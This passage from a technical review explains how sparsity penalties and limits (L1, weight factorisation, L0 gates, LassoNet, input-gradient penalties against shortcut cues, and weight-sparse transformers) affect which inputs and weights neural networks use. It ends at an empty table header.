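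Zhao and Yu's general test, which they call the irrepresentable condition, is easy to apply when the true weights are known. We predict each unneeded input from the needed ones by least squares, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that needed input's true weight, and add up the results. If the total is between −1 and 1 for every unneeded input, L1 with a suitable λ finds the right inputs once there is enough data. If any total is outside that range, L1 doesn't find them reliably. The total is 4/3 in the first example and 0 in the second.

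An always-black pixel or an independent noise input has a total of 0, so L1 can remove it. The test fails for redundant inputs, which are common. It is guaranteed to pass if all correlations between inputs are below 1 ÷ (2q − 1), where q is the number of needed inputs. This limit is 0.11 for 5 needed inputs and 0.01 for 50. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far more closely correlated than that.

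Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation patterns to see how often the condition holds. With 32 inputs, 4 of them needed, it held in 83% of draws. With 256 inputs, it held in 19.5% of draws when 32 were needed and in none when 64 or more were needed. The condition may hold more or less often in real data, but L1's choice of inputs doesn't prove that those inputs are needed or that the others aren't.

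They trace the failure to shrinkage, since the penalty shrinks the weights on the other inputs and the unneeded input compensates. Refitting all three inputs by least squares would bring the weight on x₃ close to zero, but not exactly to zero with finite data. They suggest either searching among subsets of the inputs that L1 kept or using a penalty closer to L0, which shrinks large weights less but is harder to minimise.

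Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial LassoNet* that L1 methods can also select inputs that are useful only because of correlations in the training data, which may disappear when conditions change. They train partly on inputs altered slightly in the direction that most harms the model's predictions. On digits with misleading colours, this improved accuracy under changed conditions by 4.4% and made the selected set 6.3% more reproducible. They also report a 5.3% gain in test accuracy on a lung cancer dataset, but it has only 87 samples, with about 17 in the test set, so the gain amounts to roughly one patient.

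### Why gradient descent misses zero

Specialised programs find the exact minimum for linear models. Neural networks rely on gradient descent, which has trouble with L1 because the penalty has a corner at zero. Its slope is λ just above zero and −λ just below, so the steps don't shrink as a weight nears zero, and the weight overshoots. With a learning rate of 0.1, a λ of 0.5 and no gradient from the task loss, a weight of 0.03 moves to −0.02, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating. A lower learning rate makes the jumps smaller but doesn't produce exact zeros.

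In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2023) tested this on a lasso problem with a known solution. Plain gradient descent did not reach a sparse solution at any learning rate they tried.

Deleting the small weights after training doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. At 80% accuracy, plain L1 followed by pruning needed twice as many weights as a method that minimises the same penalty smoothly.

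The most direct fix is to apply soft thresholding after every gradient step, with a threshold equal to the learning rate times λ. A weight that the penalty would have pushed past zero is then set to exactly zero. *LassoNet* uses a version of this.

### Writing each weight as a product

Ziyin and Wang's smooth alternative replaces every weight w with a product of two trainable numbers, w = u × v, and applies ordinary weight decay to both:

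task loss + (λ ÷ 2) × (u² + v²)

Many pairs of u and v give the same weight, but their penalties differ. A weight of 0.09 has a penalty of 0.09λ when written as 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.41λ when written as 0.9 × 0.1. The penalty is smallest when u and v are equal in size, and it then equals λ|w|, the L1 penalty. Ziyin and Wang prove that every local minimum of the new objective corresponds to one of the original L1 objective, so the change adds no new bad solutions.

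The penalty no longer has a corner at zero. For the weight whose least-squares value is 0.4, the task loss makes u and v grow at a rate of 0.4 times their size when they are small, while the decay shrinks them at 0.5 times their size. Both therefore shrink by a constant percentage per step instead of jumping back and forth. They approach zero without reaching it, so in practice a final cutoff saves time. Ziyin and Wang suggest a cutoff of 0.001 for neural networks.

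In 2023 experiments with the method, ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one weight in 500 left, compared with about 93% for the full network. The method added about 5% to training time and did not noticeably increase memory use at ordinary batch sizes.

They also used it to select inputs from gene datasets averaging about 300 samples and 40,000 genes. A linear model and a neural network shared one adjustable factor per gene, so the penalty could remove a gene from both. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 28.0% for an established selection method and 12.8% for a network trained with plain L1. The datasets had between 6 and 15 classes, so these scores are less poor than they would be with two classes. They don't measure whether the selected genes were the right ones.

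Kolb and colleagues extend the idea to more factors. With D factors per weight, the charge becomes λ|w|^(2/D), so three factors give an ℓp penalty with p = ⅔ and four give p = ½. The table shows how many times smaller the network could become while staying within 5 percentage points of the full network's accuracy:

| Network and images | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors | Best pruning method tested |
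|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

The advantage over pruning nearly disappears on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Allowing a five-point drop in accuracy is also generous, since a network that falls from 95% to 90% makes twice as many mistakes. The comparison shows how far these networks can shrink within that allowance, but not how many weights they can lose without becoming less accurate.

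More factors also make training harder to set up. The slope for one factor is multiplied by all the others, so if three of four factors start at 0.1, the fourth receives a thousandth of the usual slope and may never move. Kolb and colleagues avoid this by choosing starting values that aren't too close to zero. Starting every weight at zero, which works for black pixels in a one-layer classifier, would prevent any learning here. Sparsity also depends on the learning rate. A network trained with a low rate didn't become sparse at all, though it was as accurate as one that lost 99.4% of its weights when trained with a high rate. The best results came from starting rates just below the point where training became unstable.

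### Random gates for L0

An L0 penalty is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Louizos and colleagues get around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 and penalizing the probability that the gate is open. That probability changes smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust it.

To draw a gate, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1, with an adjustable setting that controls its typical size. It rescales the number to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. After training, a formula without randomness gives each gate its final value.

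In a 2017 experiment on MNIST, a network had one gate per pixel and one per hidden neuron. It kept 219 of the 784 pixels and had a test error of 1.4%. This is close to what we want from a penalty, since the network dropped most of its inputs and still classified the digits well.

L0 gates were less successful in larger networks. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports hundreds of experiments with the gates on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks either kept their full accuracy and all their weights, or became sparse and did little better than guessing. On a translation task, the gates worked well at low and moderate sparsity, but removing the smallest weights during training gave better results at high sparsity.

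One reason Gale and colleagues give is that a gate can be closed for much of training and still be open in the final network. With the settings Louizos and colleagues used, this happens to gates that are closed up to 69% of the time. A network can therefore look sparse during training and have few zeros afterwards.

More recently, Gao and colleagues tried the gates on a small language model. With a strong penalty, all the weights often switched off and the model stopped learning, so they removed the incentive to go below a chosen number of weights. Even then, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity than with a hard limit on nonzero weights. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also mentions reports that the gates' randomness causes problems in large networks and that their settings are hard to tune.

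### Removing whole inputs

A penalty on individual weights may set most of them to zero and still leave every input connected. A group penalty instead applies to the L2 norm of all the first-layer weights from one input. This norm has a corner where the whole group is zero, so all the weights in the group can reach zero together.

*LassoNet* takes a different route. It adds a direct linear connection from each input to the output, with weight θ_j for input j, alongside an ordinary network. Training minimises

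task loss + λ × (sum of |θ_j|)

under the rule that every first-layer weight W_jk from input j to neuron k satisfies

|W_jk| ≤ M × |θ_j|

If θ_j is zero, all the first-layer weights from that input must also be zero, so the input does not affect the output. The constant M sets how far the network can depart from a linear model. With M = 0 only the lasso remains, and with a very large M the rule has almost no effect.

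Lemhadri and colleagues ran a small but direct test of whether a penalty removes irrelevant inputs. They added 13 inputs of pure noise to the 13 real inputs in a dataset of Boston house prices. Test error was lowest when the model used 13 inputs, 12 of which were real.

They also measured the accuracy of networks restricted to 50 selected inputs:

| Data | Number of inputs | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with 50 |
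|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Phone motion sensors | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% |

These 2019 figures come from networks retrained on the selected inputs, so shrinkage doesn't explain the losses. Fifty pixels are evidently too few for MNIST, but 50 sensor readings are almost enough to recognise an activity. The right number of inputs depends on the data, and fixing a number in advance can remove useful inputs along with the irrelevant ones.

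The linear connection is a weak guide to inputs that matter only in combination. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin has any linear relation to the answer, so θ for each coin brings no direct benefit. But the network can use a coin only if its θ is nonzero, which adds to the penalty. A large M reduces this penalty because a small θ is then sufficient.

### The sparsest network that fits the data

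None of these results guarantees that a network has as few weights as possible. *Global Minimizers of ℓp-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) proves such a guarantee for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

One penalty is computed by multiplying each neuron's input weights and bias by its output weight, raising the absolute values to the power p, and adding everything up. For any dataset, there is a threshold p* such that, for every p between 0 and p*, the networks with the smallest penalty among those that fit the training data exactly also have the fewest nonzero input weights and biases in their active neurons.

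A small p works because it makes the penalty depend more on the number of weights and less on their size. Splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of ½ leaves the L1 penalty at 1, but raises the penalty with p = ½ from 1 to 1.41. L1 therefore doesn't favour one neuron over several that do the same job. For data with a single input, networks with the lowest L1 penalty can have any number of neurons, while for p below 1 they never need more than the number of data points minus two.

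The theorem describes the objective's global minimum, which training may not reach. An ℓp penalty becomes infinitely steep near zero, so a weight can get stuck there. In the first example, one weight has a best value of 2.85 with p = ½. The task loss pulls it upwards with a slope of about 3, but below about 0.007 the penalty pulls it down more strongly. If the weight gets that close to zero, gradient descent will take it to zero and keep it there.

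Nakhleh and Nowak also know of no efficient way to calculate p*. They experimented on two small artificial datasets. On the one-input dataset, training with p = 0.4 found the sparsest network. On the other, they could check only that the networks stayed within the theoretical limit.

Even the sparsest exact fit may use irrelevant inputs. If a noise input happens to match all the labels in a small training set, a network that uses only that input could be as sparse as one that uses the real cause. The theorem shows how to get the fewest weights, but more data is needed to tell whether they are on the right inputs.

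### Sparse final layers

Many of these difficulties disappear if the penalty applies only to the last layer. Once the earlier layers are fixed, the last one is a linear classifier. Every local minimum of cross-entropy with an L1 penalty is then a global minimum, so training can't get stuck with a useful weight at zero.

Label-free concept models, which Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced in 2023, classify images with a sparse final layer. A language model proposes concepts that might help to recognise each class, such as "a long tail". The network scores each image on every concept, and the final layer uses these scores to choose the class. Each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights, so a person can read the whole list.

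On ImageNet, the concept model was 72.0% accurate and the ordinary network 76.1%. Making the ordinary network's final layer similarly sparse, without concepts, reduced its accuracy only to 74.4%, so the concepts caused much of the loss. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was again the most accurate, at 70.1%, but the concept model, at 65.1%, did better than a sparse layer on the original neurons, at 58.3%. The accuracy lost by making the final layer sparse therefore depends heavily on what the layer's inputs represent.

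This penalty doesn't apply to the earlier layers. A sparse final layer can show which concepts count towards "cat", but the concept scores may still depend on irrelevant pixels.

### Penalty strength and early losses

Every method here requires choosing λ, and in deep networks a small change in λ can have a large effect. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014) reports that L1 produced different levels of sparsity only within a very narrow range of λ. Slightly above that range, all the weights went to zero.

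The product trick suggests why. If a signal passes through two weights in a row, u and v, the L1 penalty on both is at least 2λ × √|uv|. L1 therefore acts on the whole path like an ℓp penalty with p = ½ and has the same trap near zero. As one weight shrinks, the loss's slope with respect to the other shrinks too, so both can shrink to zero together.

The penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. If pixel brightness is coded from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same predictions need weights only 1/255 as large, and the penalty shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling all inputs to the same variance avoids this. A similar problem arises when the penalty applies only to the first layer of a ReLU network, because training can shrink that layer's weights and enlarge later ones without changing the output. Ziyin and Wang therefore advise adding a little weight decay to the other layers. *LassoNet*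 does not penalize its later layers, so it has the same problem in principle.

A strong penalty can also remove parts of a network before training has made them useful. In the elastic-material networks, the stronger penalty cut many of the original 64 neurons early in training, and the error on the training data temporarily rose. Lemhadri and colleagues avoid this by training the full network first and then increasing λ in small steps, each starting from the previous solution. This gave lower test errors than starting with a sparse network and gradually reducing the penalty. It also produces a series of networks, from dense to empty, with little more computation than training one. Choosing among them still requires data held back from training, unless the method adjusts λ automatically to meet an accuracy limit.

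## Can the loss penalise reliance on irrelevant inputs directly?

In a network with hidden layers, the size of a weight is a poor indicator of how much an input matters. Some objectives therefore penalise an input's effect on the output instead of the size of its weights. They measure this effect with the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly and the weights stay fixed.

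Suppose one input feeds a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on changes only while they are active. Then

input gradient = sum over active neurons of (incoming weight × outgoing weight)

If an input feeds two active neurons with incoming weights of 5 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel (5 − 5 = 0) and the input has no effect on the output. If it instead feeds a hundred active neurons with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1, each unit of input changes the output by 100 × 0.01 = 1. An L2 penalty on these weights would be 26 times as large in the first case as in the second, although only the second network uses the input.

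A penalty on input gradients also affects always-black pixels, whose weights cross-entropy does not change. The input gradient at such a pixel can be nonzero even though the pixel is always 0, because changing its value would change the scores. But in a one-layer classifier, the penalty pushes a pixel's ten weights towards each other rather than towards zero, since ten equal weights have no effect on the probabilities. The border pixels would lose their influence, but their weights could still look nonzero in a plot.

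### Charging for every input

Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO* (2017), put an L1 charge on the input gradients, with no human guidance about which inputs matter:

training objective = cross-entropy + λ × (sum over inputs of |input gradient|)

The output in this case is the log probability averaged over all classes. They count an input as used on an example if its gradient is at least a tenth of the largest one:

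| Data | Inputs | Score, plain | Score, with charge | Used, plain | Used, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 49 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 8 | 2 |
| Income | 89 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 35 | 9 |
| Deaths from sepsis | 47 | 0.708 | 0.827 | 35 | 20 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 4,167 | 35 |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 408 | 166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 80.9% | 79.3% | 1,472 | 1,432 |

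The first four scores are the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The sepsis gain looks large partly because the plain network overfitted, and a simple linear model scored 0.809. The penalty clearly hurt performance on the newsgroup posts. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the score by 1.6 points and hardly reduced the number of inputs used.

In the artificial data, the label depends on two inputs, but which two varies across six regions. The penalty applies to each example separately, so the network could use different inputs in different regions. It used two on average, which is the correct number. This kind of sparsity doesn't make the weights much easier to read. On MNIST, the number of inputs used fell by 59%, but the sum of the absolute weights fell by only 11%.

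The networks also became less certain. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities changes at (1 − 2p) times the rate of the score, where p is the probability of the first class. This factor is zero at p = 0.5, so a network can reduce the penalty by predicting probabilities closer to 0.5 as well as by ignoring inputs. The penalty also discourages the use of suppressors, which a good classifier needs.

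### Marking the inputs to ignore

Earlier in 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had charged only for inputs that a person marks as irrelevant:

training objective = cross-entropy + λ × (sum of (A_nj × g_nj)²) + a small L2 penalty

A_nj is 1 if the person has marked input j in example n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient g_nj is the rate at which the summed log probabilities change with that input.

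Their main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each digit image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly and 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as on MNIST without squares.

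The square is a misleading cue rather than an irrelevant input in the sense used so far, because it carries information about the label in the training data. A person marks it because that relation won't hold outside the training data, which no objective computed only from that data can be used to detect.

In another test, they combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same either way. Deleting the four flower columns would have been simpler. The penalty is more useful when the irrelevant cue changes position, as the grey square does, or when the annotations of irrelevant inputs are imprecise.

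Marking irrelevant inputs takes work, but only some examples need it. On small images that either of two rules could classify, marking about 1,000 images (5%) made the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some marked images. Ross and colleagues also tried marking inputs without a person. They marked the inputs the first network relied on most, then trained a second network to avoid relying on them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached normal accuracy. Someone must still choose between the networks, and the one that uses the irrelevant cue will usually score better on the training data.

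### Flat at the training points

The main weakness of these charges is that they measure the gradient only at the training examples. The two neurons from the start of this section can show the problem. Give them biases of −2 and −3, so that the output is

max(0, 5x − 2) − max(0, 5x − 3)

At x = 0 both neurons are off, and at x = 1 their contributions to the gradient cancel, so the gradient is zero at both points. The output still changes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If x is always 0 for one class and 1 for the other, the network can classify every example using x alone without incurring a penalty.

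*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models for fitting smooth functions. Even with a gradient of zero at every training point, the fitted function can depend on the marked input elsewhere, unless the whole function is very smooth. Similarly, a small neural network's boundary ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but that much smoothing can stop a network from learning the patterns it needs.

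An alternative is to change the inputs marked as irrelevant during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. The changes can be random, or the program can search for the one that does the most harm. For small networks, it can also calculate a guaranteed range for the output over all allowed changes. In the two-neuron example, changing x from 1 to 0 would show that the network relies on it.

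Adding random noise to the irrelevant inputs works poorly when the cue covers many of them. Suppose a linear model has several marked inputs that each equal the label exactly, and one legitimate input that equals the label plus noise with a variance of 0.1. If training adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each marked input, a single marked input gets 9% of the total weight, but 100 of them together get 91%, because their noise averages out. A squared gradient penalty has the same problem, because in a linear model with squared error, adding noise with variance σ² to the marked inputs is equivalent to adding σ² times the sum of their squared weights to the loss. The penalty's coefficient λ must therefore grow with the number of marked inputs.

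Heo and colleagues compared the gradient charge with a search for harmful changes, and with both together. The figures are average test accuracies in percent:

| Images | Plain | Gradient charge | Harmful changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits beside a decoy | 15.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 96.9 |
| Plant leaves, background removed | 71.3 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| Skin lesions | 77.3 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
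| Everyday objects | 96.4 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

In the first experiment, the decoy fills half of the image and reveals the digit during training but not during testing. The gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to both halves, and its gradients on the decoy were still 26% as large as those on the digit. With guaranteed output ranges, they were 5% as large.

Average accuracy can hide a serious drop in accuracy on one group. On the skin images, where a coloured patch appears only beside harmless lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%.

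### Setting bounds on importance

Averaging the gradient along a path also addresses the local-gradient problem. An input's integrated gradient is the average gradient with respect to that input along a straight line from a baseline to the actual example, multiplied by the change in the input. In the two-neuron example, the gradient is 5 over one fifth of the path from 0 to 1 and zero elsewhere, so the integrated gradient is 1, which equals the change in output.

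Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, turn these values into shares by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values. The user then sets bounds on how much larger one input's average share should be than another's. If d is the actual difference, ε the lower bound and δ the upper bound, the charge is

max(ε − d, 0) + max(d − δ, 0)

With bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, a difference of 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.05, and a difference of 0.2 adds none. When the gradients of the task loss and the penalty conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each, so that a small enough step lowers both the loss and the penalty.

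The bounds can rank inputs but don't reliably remove any of them. Shares can be positive or negative, so an input that raises the output on half of the examples and lowers it on the rest can have an average share near zero even though it strongly affects every prediction.

The evidence for the method is also weak. In the only experiment, which used artificial data, a linear model had a mean squared error of 1,004 without the penalty and 292 with it, but the penalty didn't make the model satisfy the bounds any better. Least squares already finds the linear model with the lowest training error, and 1,000 examples are plenty for ten inputs, so the model without the penalty had almost certainly not finished training. The comparison therefore can't show that the bounds improved accuracy.

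### Cues that have no location

A person can mark a grey square, but not a slight change in brightness or the colour of a laboratory stain, which affects the whole image. For such cues, a method called RR-ClArC charges for a direction in a hidden layer. It compares the activations of images with and without the cue to find the direction v in which they differ, then adds

λ × (gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer · v)²

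This requires only a yes-or-no label for each image, but if v also points partly towards a useful feature, the charge suppresses that too.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested both kinds of charge on medical images with planted cues. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some melanoma images, and a timestamp to some images of diseased digestive tracts. They then tested the networks on images without the cue and on images where every class had it. For ResNet-50, the charge on marked pixels had these effects:

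| Images | No cue, plain | No cue, with charge | Cue everywhere, plain | Cue everywhere, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 87% | 84% | 28% | 51% |
| Digestive tract | 97% | 97% | 62% | 82% |

The penalty helped a lot when the cue became misleading, but the skin network still did far worse than on images without the cue. RR-ClArC did better on both sets, and its accuracy on the altered images was close to its accuracy on the clean ones.

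In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) designed a method, SITAR, to work without labels for the cue. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, ideally one for each independent feature, such as colour. During training, it adds noise to each number in proportion to that number's correlation with the label. When the noise is small, this works much like a penalty on squared gradients that is largest for the most predictive features.

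The method assumes that the feature most predictive of the label is the misleading one. The coloured version of MNIST meets this assumption by design. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. In the main version, colour matches 90% of the labels. In an ordinary dataset, the most predictive feature could just as well be the one the network should use.

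### Accuracy before and after the cue changes

The coloured digits show why one accuracy figure isn't enough. Pal and colleagues varied how often colour matched the label in training, then tested on similar images and on images with the relation reversed:

| Colour matches label | Similar images, plain | Similar images, SITAR | Reversed, plain | Reversed, SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
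| 70% | 73.8% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 72.1% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 70.8% | 0% | 70.3% |

At 90%, some drop in accuracy on similar images is unavoidable, because a network that ignores colour can't exceed 75%. At 50%, colour carries no information, so ignoring it shouldn't lower accuracy, but the method still lowers it by 5.6 points because its noise also affects useful features.

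Results on photographs show a similar trade-off. When the task was to classify birds as waterbirds or not, with the background as the irrelevant cue, SITAR raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 72.6% to 87.3%, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.1%. On tissue images from hospitals not included in training, SITAR raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.3%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

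Whether to accept such a drop in accuracy depends on where the network will be used. Ignoring a cue that will always be there only makes predictions worse, but if the cue may disappear or reverse, the higher score of the network trained without the penalty is misleading.

### The cost of training and tuning

Reducing an input gradient during training requires computing how that gradient changes with each weight. This takes second derivatives, which add computation to every step. In an independent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that RR-ClArC made each pass through the data about 10% to 100% longer. Integrated gradients take more computation because they require a gradient at several points on each path, and Fouladi and Rahmani used 20 points.

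The strength λ is harder to choose. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the network loses useful features as well. The best values in the medical tests differed by orders of magnitude. The usual method is to pick the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same cue, this favours networks that use it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross et al.) instead recommends raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. On Decoy MNIST, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

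Held-out examples that contradict the cue would give a better test, but they can be very scarce. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used, the rarest combination of class and cue had eight training images and two held-out ones. Accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to help much in choosing among strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. RR-ClArC usually came second in their comparison. The most consistent method added training images altered to change the cue but not the correct label, which makes the cue a weaker predictor of the label.

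## What does a language model lose when most weights are held at zero?

With a penalty, the number of weights that end at zero depends on the penalty's strength, which is hard to choose. With a hard limit, the programmer directly chooses how many weights may be nonzero, and the training program sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues trained their sparse transformers this way. For a given total size, the sparser models predict text less accurately, and a sparse model needs far more compute to match a dense one.

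### A limit instead of a penalty

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, and they learn from Python code that larger language models wrote. Most have eight layers and 2,048 channels, where a channel is one position in the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Every training step has three parts:

1. Calculate the cross-entropy for the next token and its slope for every weight, including weights that are currently zero.
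2. Update all the weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to exactly zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which at most two can be nonzero, and the current values are 0.90, −0.40, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.91, −0.38, 0.05 and −0.02. The program keeps the first two, which are largest in magnitude, and resets the others to zero. The third weight would have had to move by more than 0.38 in one update to stay nonzero. Adam's running averages of past slopes build up across steps and can make an update larger, but the weight itself starts again from zero each time.

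Once a weight is set to zero, it is therefore hard for it to become nonzero again. If the final limit on nonzero weights applied from the first step, which weights stayed nonzero would depend largely on their random starting values. Gao and colleagues instead start with a dense model and tighten the limit steadily over the first half of training. With a final target of one weight in a thousand, half of the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training, and 10% are nonzero at the 45% mark. The limit then falls from 10% to 0.1% by the halfway point.

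The limit covers the biases and embeddings as well as the other weights, and every matrix keeps the same share of its entries. The one part of the model that stays dense is a table that adjusts the next-token prediction using only the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It lowers the loss, is easy to interpret, and frees the sparse weights from storing which tokens commonly follow each other.

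The models also have mild activation sparsity. At many points in each layer, the program keeps the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helps, but too much worsens the tradeoff between accuracy and circuit size.

### The limit selects by size, not relevance

The training objective here is ordinary cross-entropy, so the limit on nonzero weights, not the objective, removes the weight on an always-black pixel. In the digit classifier, weight decay would slowly shrink the border weights while the useful ones grew. As the limit tightened, the border weights would be among the smallest and would be set to zero.

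This works only if the limit roughly matches the number of weights the task needs. If the digit classifier kept only eight weights, at least two of the ten digits would have no weight on any pixel. When the limit is too high, useless weights stay, because the program always keeps as many as the limit allows. With a limit of eight and only five useful weights, it keeps three useless ones.

Another training rule can preserve useless weights. Every neuron must keep at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron without connections is dead and cannot recover. Gao and colleagues found that this rule raised the loss, and they suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive. They aren't sure they would use it again.

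The scale of a channel's values matters here, as it does with a penalty, because a channel with typically large values can have a strong effect through a small weight. The models rescale each token's whole list of channels before every block, but individual channels can still differ in size.

### Circuits about 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues measure readability on each of their 20 Python tasks by finding the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 and counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. They average the counts across tasks with a geometric mean, so one huge circuit doesn't dominate the result. For example, circuits with 100 and 10,000 edges have a geometric mean of 1,000 edges and an arithmetic mean of 5,050.

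The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, meaning the cross-entropy on ordinary Python code. This was also true for stricter and looser task losses. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the comparison with models trained on short stories. On two of the three tasks, both about matching pronouns to names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also doubts that the pruned circuits work in the same way as the intact models.

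In their main scaling experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights separately. Their models had 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and the largest had about 1.9 billion weights in total. Reducing the nonzero weights while keeping the total fixed made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total while keeping the nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

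Adding weights that are all zero can improve a model because it gives the training procedure more places to put the nonzero weights, and their positions are part of what the model learns. Recording which 0.9 million of 7.4 million weights are nonzero takes about 4.5 bits per nonzero weight, compared with about 12.5 bits if there are 1.9 billion possible positions. A wider model also has fewer nonzero weights per neuron, so each neuron has fewer connections to trace.

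Training on more text did not give the same double improvement. It lowered the pretraining loss, but the circuits generally grew.

### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

The clearest example is the circuit that determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 edges. OpenAI describes it as five channels, two neurons in the first layer, and two attention channels in a later layer, one that finds the right token and one that copies information from it.

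The process begins at the opening quotation mark, where one channel indicates a single mark and another indicates a double mark. Two neurons combine these channels into two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

The model then has to move the type to the end of the string, perhaps dozens of tokens later. It does this through attention. The current token has a number called a query, and every earlier token has a key and a value. The model multiplies the query by each key, applies softmax to the products, and averages the values using the results as weights.

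In this circuit, the key comes from the signal that detects a quotation mark, and the value comes from the signal that records its type. The query is nearly constant. Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other tokens. The products are 8 and 0, so softmax gives the opening mark 98% of the weight. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the weighted average is 0.98 or −0.98. The fifth channel carries this result, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

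The query varies slightly. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across ordinary Python code, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it entirely. Treating the query as constant therefore misses about a sixth of its contribution to reducing the loss on ordinary code.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the whole model, and this task uses nine of them. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, two neurons alone would have more than 8,000 edges. A person could list all 41 edges and ask what each one is for, without knowing in advance which task to look at.

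Most circuits are much harder to read than this one. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each, including removing unneeded parts that pruning had missed. The parts of a circuit that counts nested brackets have about 1,500 edges to the rest of the model. In the scaling experiment, the average circuit had very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, depending on the model.

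Finding the circuits also takes computation. The pruning procedure has eight settings that are hard to choose, so the researchers search for good values separately for each combination of model and task. Each search takes 256 pruning runs, or 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks.

### Keeping the training stable

Sparse training was unstable without several additions to the basic procedure. Gao and colleagues tested many of these by removing or changing them one at a time in models with 256 to 1,024 channels:

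| Technique | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
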